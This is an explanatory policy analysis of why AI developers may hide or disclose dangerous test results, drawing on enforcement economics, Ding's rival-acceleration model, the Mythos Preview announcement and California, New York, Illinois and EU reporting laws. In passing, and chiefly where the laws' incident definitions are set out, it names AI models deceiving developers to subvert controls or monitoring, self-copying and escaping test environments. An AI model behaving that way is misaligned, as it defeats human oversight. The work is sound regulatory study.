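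Some laws already punish the failure to report an incident, separately from any penalty for the incident itself. Kaplow and Shavell mention an American law under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or prison. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. But an outsider can recognise a chemical spill or a car crash. To punish a developer for hiding a test result, a prosecutor would have to show that the result existed, that it was serious enough to report and that the company understood this. A law that requires developers to report "dangerous" capabilities without defining the term would give the company an easy defence.

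A developer might also report a minor danger to hide a major one. Kaplow and Shavell studied a version of their model in which offences differ in seriousness and a firm that reports must say which one it committed. The best policy is to examine firms most often when they report nothing, somewhat less often when they report minor offences, and never when they admit to the worst offences. An agency that treated any report as proof of good faith would encourage firms to confess to something small. This worry is realistic, since *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations firms reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency were typically minor.

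### Where the assumptions fail

The reporting condition assumes that the firm knows it has something to report. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that it may not, giving the example of a company that does not realise one of its chemicals is a regulated poison. AI developers probably face this problem more than chemical companies do, because their tests can miss so much. Someone in the company may also know about a danger that the people responsible for reporting never hear about. A higher penalty cannot make a company report a danger that nobody has noticed, though it might persuade the company to improve its internal communication.

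The firm also needs some idea of p, as does the regulator when it sets r. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people stay silent because they underestimate the risk, while others know they are particularly unlikely to be caught. Suppose the average detection probability is 0.2, but half the firms face 0.35 and the other half 0.05. If F is $50 million and the penalty after reporting is $10 million, firms in the first group will report because they expect to lose $17.5 million by staying silent, while those in the second group will stay silent because they expect to lose only $2.5 million. The regulator would hear from the firms it was most likely to catch and might conclude that the system was working well. There are too few known cases of AI companies concealing internal test results for anyone to estimate p with much confidence.

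Examiners can also miss dangers. If an examiner overlooks half of the dangers in the models it examines, the effective detection probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the highest workable reporting penalty falls from $10 million to $5 million. Kaplow and Shavell show that such errors make all enforcement less effective but increase the relative advantage of self-reporting, since the agency would otherwise need even more examinations to deter the same offences. The quality of an AI regulator's tests therefore affects both what it finds and what firms report to it.

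Firms can reduce p deliberately. Heyes (1994) reports extensive anecdotal evidence that companies in the United States and elsewhere have found ways to make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. An AI developer could do this easily, for instance by discussing test results only in conversation. Higher penalties may encourage such behaviour. Heyes's later survey describes models in which firms can also pay lawyers to contest a penalty, and in one of them, by Nowell and Shogren, a larger fine can lead to more illegal dumping. A legislature that raises F should therefore expect concealment and litigation to offset some of the effect, and might want to require companies to keep records of their tests.

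Other evidence suggests the condition is too pessimistic about firms. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where environmental officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, averaging $221. An expected penalty of about $6 per violation should hardly deter anyone, yet firms in such systems comply most of the time. Some companies appear to be honest even when it isn't profitable. Friesen and Gangadharan (2011) ran experiments in which participants could steal money or lie about accidents in a production task. They found that dishonesty varied with the task and with whether reporting was compulsory, and concluded that people's own motives can often override financial incentives.

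AI developers may have such motives too, and some have disclosed unwelcome findings when no law required it. But a participant in an experiment is not giving up $30 million, and a regulator needs to hear from the least honest developers as well as the most honest. Heyes also mentions the economist Bruno Frey's argument that people become less willing to do something voluntarily when others try to force them. If Frey is right, a small penalty for silence could be worse than none, because it might weaken a company's sense of duty without giving it much to fear.

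### When the harm is larger than the firm

Fines work best when the offender can pay for the damage. Becker showed that if catching offenders cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offence and would exactly compensate the victims. Kaplow and Shavell take the maximum penalty to be the offender's entire wealth and assume that it at least equals the harm. That assumption is reasonable for most pollution but may not hold when an AI system helps someone start an epidemic.

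Suppose a developer worth $20 billion discovers that its new model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and that fixing the problem would mean a delay costing $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But the developer can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so it releases the model. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. Raising the legal penalty to $200 billion would make no difference, because the firm could not pay it.

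A penalty for silence can still work if the authority discovers the silence before the disaster. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding the hidden test result before release, a fine of $3 billion, which the firm could pay, would create an expected penalty of $600 million and make the delay cheaper than silence. If the authority would learn of the result only through the disaster itself, the chance of detection would be 1%, and even a fine that took everything the firm owned would be too small. Victims who come forward afterwards can help enforce the reporting of ordinary misuse and incidents, but for the worst dangers the authority has to be able to find out in advance.

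Prison is another way to make the penalty greater than what a firm can pay. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the threat of prison for people who stay silent lets the authority carry out fewer examinations, and that nobody goes to prison if everyone reports and the examiners make no mistakes. With AI, examiners would make mistakes, and a court might hesitate to imprison an executive over a disputed test result.

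In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when the harm can exceed the largest possible penalty and examinations are cheap enough, the best policy may be to examine every firm that has not confessed to one of the most serious offences. Examining thousands of factories would be very expensive, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. It would be harder to make each examination both cheap and reliable. If an examiner visited every developer but missed half of the serious dangers, a developer hiding one would still have an even chance of escaping detection.

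## Why a firm may avoid testing or keep a warning from rivals

The reporting condition assumes that the firm has already run its test and found a danger, so the firm only has to compare what it would lose by reporting with what it would lose by staying silent. An older argument in economics suggests that a firm should rarely gain from silence, because others will infer that it has something bad to hide.

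Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds up to 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie but can be vague or say nothing. If the label is blank, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". In the same way, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, the seller with the strongest reason to mislead.

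*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) extended the idea to a firm trying to persuade its regulator. The firm can conceal its data but can't falsify them. The regulator responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the firm holds back is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five AI developers have tested their models and found expected harms of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. The regulator makes each developer spend as much on safeguards as the harm it expects from that developer's model. If nobody reports, the regulator assumes that each model will cause the average harm, $30 million. The two safest developers then save money by publishing their results. That raises the average for the other three to $40 million, so the developer at $30 million publishes too,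 and then the developer at $40 million does the same. Only the developer at $50 million stays silent, and the regulator knows from its silence that its model is the most dangerous.

If AI developers behaved like this, a state would need little more than a law against lying, but the argument depends on strong conditions. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a claim afterwards at no cost, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom assumes that the regulator can verify even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". The regulator must also be able to delay a release or demand safeguards when it is suspicious, because otherwise its suspicion gives the developer no reason to disclose.

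Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller then reports the most favourable items, up to the buyer's limit. A regulator with enough staff to read only ten of a hundred test results should likewise expect the firm to submit the ten most reassuring ones. It could infer that the other ninety were no better than the worst of the ten, but not whether any of them was alarming.

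### Choosing not to know

A firm may be silent because it never ran the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled this possibility in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* and found that it stops the unravelling.

To see why, add five developers that have not tested their models and whose average expected harm is also $30 million. The regulator can't tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a result. The developers at $10 million, $20 million and $30 million still gain by publishing. The remaining seven, two tested and five untested, have an average expected harm of about $34 million. The developers at $40 million and $50 million would now look worse if they published, so they stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as riding "on the coattails" of the ones that do not know their risk. As a result, the regulator treats the untested developers as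 slightly more dangerous than they are.

A duty to disclose would expose the two hidden results, but it would also change what a test is worth to a developer that has not yet run one. Without the duty, the developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. The regulator would treat it as a risk of $10 million, $20 million or $30 million if it publishes a good result, and $34 million if it hides either of the two bad results. The average is about $26 million. If the developer doesn't test, the regulator assumes $34 million, so testing saves the developer nearly $9 million on average.

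If developers obey the disclosure duty, any developer that stays silent has not tested. The regulator treats an untested model as a risk of $30 million. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, and its results will also average $30 million, so on average the test saves nothing, and it costs money to run. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under the duty because the firm can use the result to set a better price, but it is always worth less than when disclosure is voluntary.

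Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had already found an extreme version of this effect: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." When disclosure is voluntary, a seller who claims not to have tested cannot prove it, so buyers suspect a bad result and the seller might as well test. A mandatory disclosure rule makes the claim believable, so the seller can choose not to test.

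It is less clear whether the duty does more good than harm. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but found no simple rule for when. In their model, more firms test when disclosure is voluntary, so consumers hear more good news and buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. That is a weak argument for voluntary disclosure of hazardous capabilities, because a regulator mainly needs the bad news, which firms would keep to themselves.

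Their model leaves out a better argument for voluntary disclosure. A developer that finds a danger and tells nobody may still repair its AI model or decide not to release it. If developers can fix most dangers on their own, a system with more testing and less reporting might be safer. Such a system would not help with flaws in other companies' software, which the developer can't repair.

Polinsky and Shavell found one situation in which the duty to disclose makes no difference to testing. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, consumers don't need to know the risk, and the firm wants to know it to predict its own costs. But such liability is least reliable for the worst dangers, where the developer would be unable to pay for all the harm.

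### When monitoring increases the expected penalty

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that heavy penalties can lead a firm to monitor its staff less closely for wrongdoing. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit at work, even if it tried to stop them. Monitoring lowers the company's expected penalty by deterring some crimes, but raises it by producing evidence of the crimes that still happen.

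*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which the second effect is larger. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring, so it will choose not to monitor. Raising the penalty would not help, because the company would still expect to pay 50% more in penalties if it monitored.

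Arlen and Kraakman mention a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they can also be used to convict the firm. An AI developer that stored and searched its customers' conversations would be in a similar position if the law held it responsible for everything its customers did, because it would prevent some misuse but keep a record of the rest.

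The solution is to penalise a firm less if it has monitored properly. In the example, its penalty would have to be less than two-thirds of the ordinary one, and lower still to cover the cost of monitoring. The United States tried something like this in 1991 with sentencing guidelines that reduced fines for companies with good compliance programmes. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, concludes that the reductions were too small to change companies' behaviour, especially at large firms whose managers were involved in the crime. Crimes at publicly held companies went on for as long after the guidelines as before. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of very harsh penalties can also discourage monitoring at professional firms such as the accountants Arthur Andersen.

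### Requiring the test

A government could require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if it could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to write the testing rule. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test whether the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test what happens after that or whether the smoke is poisonous.

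A rule for AI would have the same trouble, and the result could depend on details as small as the number of test attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the British government's simulated network attack. If 30% is its true success rate, a developer that ran the exercise once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. The developer could then have truthfully reported that the model had not completed the attack. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no success is about 3%.

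A law could require developers to give a model ten attempts at a task, but it would also have to specify how long each attempt lasts, what tools the model may use and how skilled the staff who set up the test must be. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could meet every requirement and still put little effort into anything the law left out. The requirements would also soon be out of date, because new models gain abilities that nobody thought to include. A regulator could instead write a more general duty, such as to test "adequately", but it would then need experts who could recognise an inadequate test.

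An imperfect rule may still be worth having. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas liability alone may produce none, and the same is probably true of testing. A single attempt at a network attack has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that a developer might never look for without a duty to test.

Any duty to test or disclose also requires some power to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm is ignorant, because the auditor has no way to find out what the firm knows. They think the state can do better because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. Without those powers, a developer could run a test, dislike the result and claim it never ran the test.

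### A warning that rivals can read

Grossman's seller always wants to look better to its one audience. But an AI developer's warning about a hazardous capability reaches competitors as well as the people who need protection, and the developer might prefer its competitors to think it is behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem.

Ding's model has two laboratories. The first runs a safety test, which may produce evidence of a dangerous capability that outsiders can verify. It also knows whether it is "advanced", meaning that it has reached a technical milestone that puts it ahead, though its rival can still catch up. Advanced laboratories are more likely to find a dangerous capability, but other laboratories sometimes find one too. If the first laboratory finds one, it either publishes a warning or says nothing.

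A warning proves that the danger is real, so defenders can start to protect themselves. It doesn't reveal how advanced the sender is, so the rival laboratory has to guess when it decides whether to accelerate its research or keep to its schedule. Accelerating is more valuable if the sender is ahead, because the rival has more catching up to do, but it is also riskier now that the danger is certain. In the version of the model worked out here, the rival will accelerate only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the sender is advanced. Ding calls this threshold u.

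The sender gains b from publishing a warning, including its own protection from an accident and any reward for reporting. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and C. If the rival accelerates after the warning, which happens with probability x, an advanced sender loses K<sub>H</sub> and any other sender loses the smaller amount K<sub>L</sub>. An advanced sender therefore publishes only if its preparation cost is below b − K<sub>H</sub>x, and any other sender only if its cost is below b − K<sub>L</sub>x.

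Suppose that C = 10, K<sub>H</sub> = 3, K<sub>L</sub> = 1 and b = 2.3, and that 60% of dangerous findings occur at advanced laboratories (q = 0.6). If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. That exceeds the rival's threshold of 40%, so it would want to accelerate after every warning. But if it always did, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 by publishing and gain only 2.3. No advanced laboratory would publish, and the rival would be accelerating in response to laboratories that weren't ahead.

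The only stable outcome in which laboratories publish lies in between. The rival accelerates just often enough to keep the advanced share of warnings at 40%, where it has no preference between accelerating and waiting. Ding shows that this happens when

x = b / b†, where b† = K<sub>H</sub> + (1 − q)u(K<sub>H</sub> − K<sub>L</sub>) / (q − u)

With these numbers, b† is 4.6, and once b reaches that value the rival accelerates after every warning. At b = 2.3, the rival therefore accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 8% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 18%, for an overall rate of 12%. The laboratories with the biggest leads withhold findings most often, even though their evidence of danger is just as good.

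### What a reward for warnings does

Suppose a government wants more warnings and offers a reward that raises b from 2.3 to 3.45. The share of dangerous findings that laboratories report rises from 12% to 18%. The probability that the rival accelerates after a warning rises from 50% to 75%. For every 1,000 dangerous findings, laboratories now give 180 warnings instead of 120, but the rival accelerates 135 times instead of 60.

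Advanced laboratories send 40% of the warnings in both cases. The reward tempts more of them to publish, but the rival responds by accelerating more often, which discourages just enough of them to bring the share back to 40%. An official who checked whether the reward had changed who was reporting might therefore wrongly conclude that competition hadn't changed. The exact 40% figure depends on there being a single rival with a single threshold. When Ding considers rivals with different costs, the advanced share rises a little with the reward, though warnings and accelerations still increase together.

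To estimate the effect on safety, Ding imagines one accident that would hurt both laboratories. In the paper's example, a warning lowers the chance of the accident by three percentage points, an acceleration after a dangerous finding raises it by four, and the sender's own protection is worth 0.75. Any part of b above 0.75 is an outside reward. The table combines these figures with those above.

| Value of a warning to the sender (b) | Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | Accelerations | Accidents prevented |
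|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 39 | 16% | 6 | 0.9 |
| 1.725 | 90 | 37.5% | 34 | 1.35 |
| 2.3 | 120 | 50% | 60 | 1.2 |
| 3.45 | 180 | 75% | 135 | 0 |

A modest reward makes an accident less likely, and the best reward raises b to 1.725. If a larger reward raises b to 3.45, the accelerations cancel all the benefit of the warnings, and beyond that the warnings make an accident more likely. If the sender had much more to lose from an accident, it would already warn often enough and the best reward would be zero.

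Ding's result is more encouraging when the laboratory receives no reward for warning. A laboratory whose only reason to warn is its own safety will do so only if the protection outweighs the extra danger from its rival. Its willingness to warn is therefore evidence that the warning makes an accident less likely. This inference depends on the laboratory sharing fully in the danger. If a developer's warning protects its own customers while its rival's haste endangers strangers, the warning could make the developer safer and everyone else less safe.

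At low values of b, it can also be stable for every laboratory to stay silent. If nobody ever warns, a rival might take the first warning as proof that the sender is far ahead and accelerate at once, which would deter any laboratory from sending one. Ding argues that this belief is implausible, because a laboratory that isn't ahead has more to gain from breaking the silence than one that is.

### A second, confidential channel

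Now suppose the sender can also report privately to defenders, without the rival finding out. Let b be 2.3 again. A private report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by two points instead of three and is worth 2.05 to the sender instead of 2.3.

An advanced laboratory gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival accelerates, so it will consider a public warning only if the chance of acceleration is no more than about 8% (0.25/3). If the chance were higher, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and a public warning would give the rival no reason to accelerate. The chance of acceleration after a public warning therefore falls from 50% to about 8%. Laboratories that are not advanced continue to publish, while advanced ones sometimes publish and sometimes report privately.

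For every 1,000 dangerous findings, there would be about 212 reports instead of 120, and only about 12 accelerations. Accidents prevented would rise from 1.2 to about 5.2. Advanced laboratories would still send 40% of the public warnings, so someone who read only those would again miss the change. These figures assume that private reports never leak, which is hard to ensure when the defenders include many companies.

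### The case of Mythos Preview

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026. By warning defenders that Claude Mythos Preview could break into the software they relied on, Anthropic also told OpenAI that it had built such a model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in a 21 April interview with the podcast Core Memory. If Altman was accusing Anthropic of inventing the danger, the AI Security Institute's tests are evidence against him. The size of the model's lead is more debatable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

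An accurate warning can also be good marketing. In Ding's model, looking advanced hurts an advanced laboratory because its rival speeds up. In practice, looking advanced may attract customers, investors and staff. Like an outside reward, this publicity would make warnings more common, but a developer's decision to publish one would no longer be good evidence that the warning made people safer.

The leaders might even warn most often if they gained more from the publicity than everyone else did. Ding discusses research by Heinle and colleagues, who found that firms with better long-term prospects had more reason to publish earnings forecasts, even though the forecasts attracted competitors. Anthropic's behaviour seems to fit this pattern at least as well as it fits Ding's prediction that leaders keep quiet.

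It is hard to tell from the public record whether the warning made OpenAI move faster, and Ding accepts that the record can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. On 14 April, a week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its hacking tools. But the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders better tools is different from rushing the next model. GPT-5.5's results could mean that OpenAI had hurried to catch up, or that it had been nearly level all along. To find out, a researcher would need to know OpenAI's pre-April plans for its computers and staff.

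A clearer example of one laboratory reacting to news of another's progress has nothing to do with safety. By OpenAI's own account, which Ding cites, the company began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The announcement also revealed more than a warning in Ding's model, which reveals only the danger. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as its first for a model that it was not selling. Competitors could read the benchmark results instead of guessing, and they had already had the accidental leak of 26 March to consider. Even a private warning would have reached a competitor, because some of the companies that defend against dangers in software are also the developer's rivals. Anthropic (2026) listed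 Google, which trains its own frontier models, among the companies that would help to secure the software.

### If the warning were compulsory

Laboratories in Ding's model choose whether to report, and the paper discusses compulsory reporting only briefly. If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, advanced laboratories could no longer keep quiet, and their share of warnings would rise from 40% to 60%. The rival would know this and accelerate after every warning.

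On the figures used above, each published finding would lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points and raise it by four, a net increase of one. A thousand compulsory public warnings would cause about ten additional accidents, whereas voluntary warnings at b = 2.3 would prevent about one. If all 1,000 reports went to the same defenders in secret, they would prevent about 30. These results depend heavily on invented numbers. If a warning lowered the risk by five points instead of three, for example, compulsory publication would prevent ten accidents. Still, the comparison suggests that who receives a compulsory report may matter more than whether reporting is compulsory.

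The model also assumes that the laboratory has run its test. A duty to publish might make a leading developer test less, both because it would have to reveal bad results and because its rivals would learn from them. The model includes only one rival, which never sends warnings of its own. It leaves out regulators who could delay a release and criminals who could read the warning and look for the same flaws. It also assumes that the lead is always small enough for the rival to close. Ding notes that with a larger lead, news of the sender's progress would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have less reason to hide that progress.

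The model applies less well to misuse and incidents. Rivals learn little about whether a developer is ahead from a report that criminals used its AI system for fraud, so they have less reason to react. They may learn more from a report that the system escaped a test environment, since escaping can take considerable skill.

Ding suggests that an oversight body or third-party evaluator keep confidential records of the tests developers must run and compare them with the warnings developers choose to publish. The comparison would show which dangerous findings stayed private and whether most of them came from the leading laboratories.

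## What the law makes AI developers disclose

Ding's proposal for a confidential record of safety tests has a partial precedent in the United States, though it lasted less than fifteen months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

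The order listed some of the results that developers had to report, such as whether a model made it easier to build a biological weapon or exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. The duty applied even if nobody had been hurt and the company had no plan to release the model. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical details, the duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

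In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report their large training runs every quarter, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

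No general federal duty has replaced it, according to Merken and Scarcella. Three states and the European Union have since written their own duties, but their incident rules mostly apply after someone has been hurt.

### Which duties are in force

In December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If a developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from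 using its models internally.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer in California to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the fine for failing to report applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law, but the state could not fine it under SB 53.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes to it with legislators. Legislators introduced the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The bill replaced the Act's whole text with one much closer to California's law and postponed its start to 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act written in 2025 may therefore be badly out of date.

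Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The incident-reporting section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later start date, so it should take effect with the rest of the law in January 2027.

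The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. In June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

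A voluntary Code of Practice defines "undue delay" in days. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still obey Article 55, but can show compliance in another way.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
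| What triggers a report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
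| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, release reports, anonymised yearly totals | Same | Same, plus redacted audits | Some summaries of safety documents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version that the Illinois General Assembly had before it.

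A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum. European law therefore allows the $120 million fine that made reporting cheaper than not reporting in the earlier example of a delayed release. None of the three states allows a fine that large, even for a repeat offence.

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. A developer must report any of the following:

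1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

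"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

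These definitions leave out some events that most people would probably expect a developer to report. If foreign spies copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was injured, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft. The European Code, however, lists theft of the weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

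SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a wider definition, under which stealing weights counts if it causes property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't affect what the company must report.

The 24-hour rule is also narrow. It applies only when a critical safety incident, meaning one of the four events, has already happened and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that learned its model was about to cause a death would not have to report it under this rule if none of the four events had yet occurred.

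The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day limit starts upon "discovering" the incident. A Californian developer that suspects an incident but has not confirmed it could argue that the 15 days have not started, which might give it a reason to investigate slowly.

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. The laws may well feel like a patchwork to a compliance department, which faces different deadlines, forms and recipients. For safety, the similarity matters more, because an event outside California's definition will usually fall outside New York's and Illinois's too.

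Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office can recommend changes to the law and consider adding reporting requirements itself, so it may be able to close a gap without waiting for the legislature.

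### A test shows help with a biological weapon

Suppose a large developer finds in a laboratory test that its new model can guide someone with little training through producing a dangerous virus. Nobody has misused the model.

This is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody has been hurt and the model has neither escaped nor deceived anyone. It also isn't a serious incident under the EU's definition, which requires harm too. The required disclosures depend on what the developer does next.

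If the developer releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. But it may publish on the day of release, so the public and the state might get no advance warning. The developer may also remove details to protect public safety, which is sensible when they explain how to make a virus. It has to keep the full version for five years but does not have to send it to anyone, so the public report could omit the most alarming part of the result without any official having read that part.

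If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, the finding might reach the Office of Emergency Services in the summary of risks from internal use. The summary is due every three months by default, but a Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the agency must agree to any other schedule. If the developer decides the model is too dangerous to use and shelves it, the developer may never have to report the finding to the state.

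A developer that released the model and claimed it could not help with biological weapons would face greater legal risk. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The laws protect the public less when a developer says nothing about a risk.

Each developer also writes its own framework, which sets out how it will test for catastrophic capabilities and what results it would consider worrying. It breaks the law if it then ignores its own rules, so a company that promises demanding tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises very little. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether developers meet their duties on frameworks and public reports, and will see the unredacted documents. The state's copy of the audit may still contain redactions.

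The EU's approach is better suited to this kind of danger. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release it. The office therefore receives a fuller account than the public does. But the reporting requirement depends on a model being put on the market, so a developer that never releases a dangerous model may again have little to submit.

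The 2023 US executive order on AI would have required the developer to report this test result in all these cases, at least if the model was large enough.

### A customer uses the model for hacking

Now suppose a developer catches a customer using its model to break into companies and steal their data. The developer closes the account.

None of the state laws contains a general duty to report misuse. A developer would have to report an attack that used its model only if the attack counted as a catastrophic risk that had materialised, which means more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. Even an attack that large might not qualify, because the definition also depends on what the model did. For weapons, it covers a model that gives expert-level assistance to a human, but for hacking the model must act with no meaningful human oversight. A $5 billion hacking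 attack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition if a criminal directed every step, even if the model had made the attack possible.

The word "meaningful" will cause arguments. Some criminals choose a target and leave the rest to the model, checking on it now and then. A developer that hadn't reported such an attack could argue that these checks were meaningful oversight, and a prosecutor could disagree.

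European law is broader here because the duty to report depends mainly on the consequences. Under the Code, a developer must report within two days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if the model contributed only indirectly. If the developer stopped the customer before any serious harm occurred, it probably wouldn't have to file an incident report. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

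So a developer could find hundreds of attempted attacks in a year and not have to report any of them. It would also have the best evidence about which crimes its model made easier. Some developers publish such cases voluntarily, as Anthropic did with the Chinese campaign, but they choose which ones to publish.

### A model leaves its test environment

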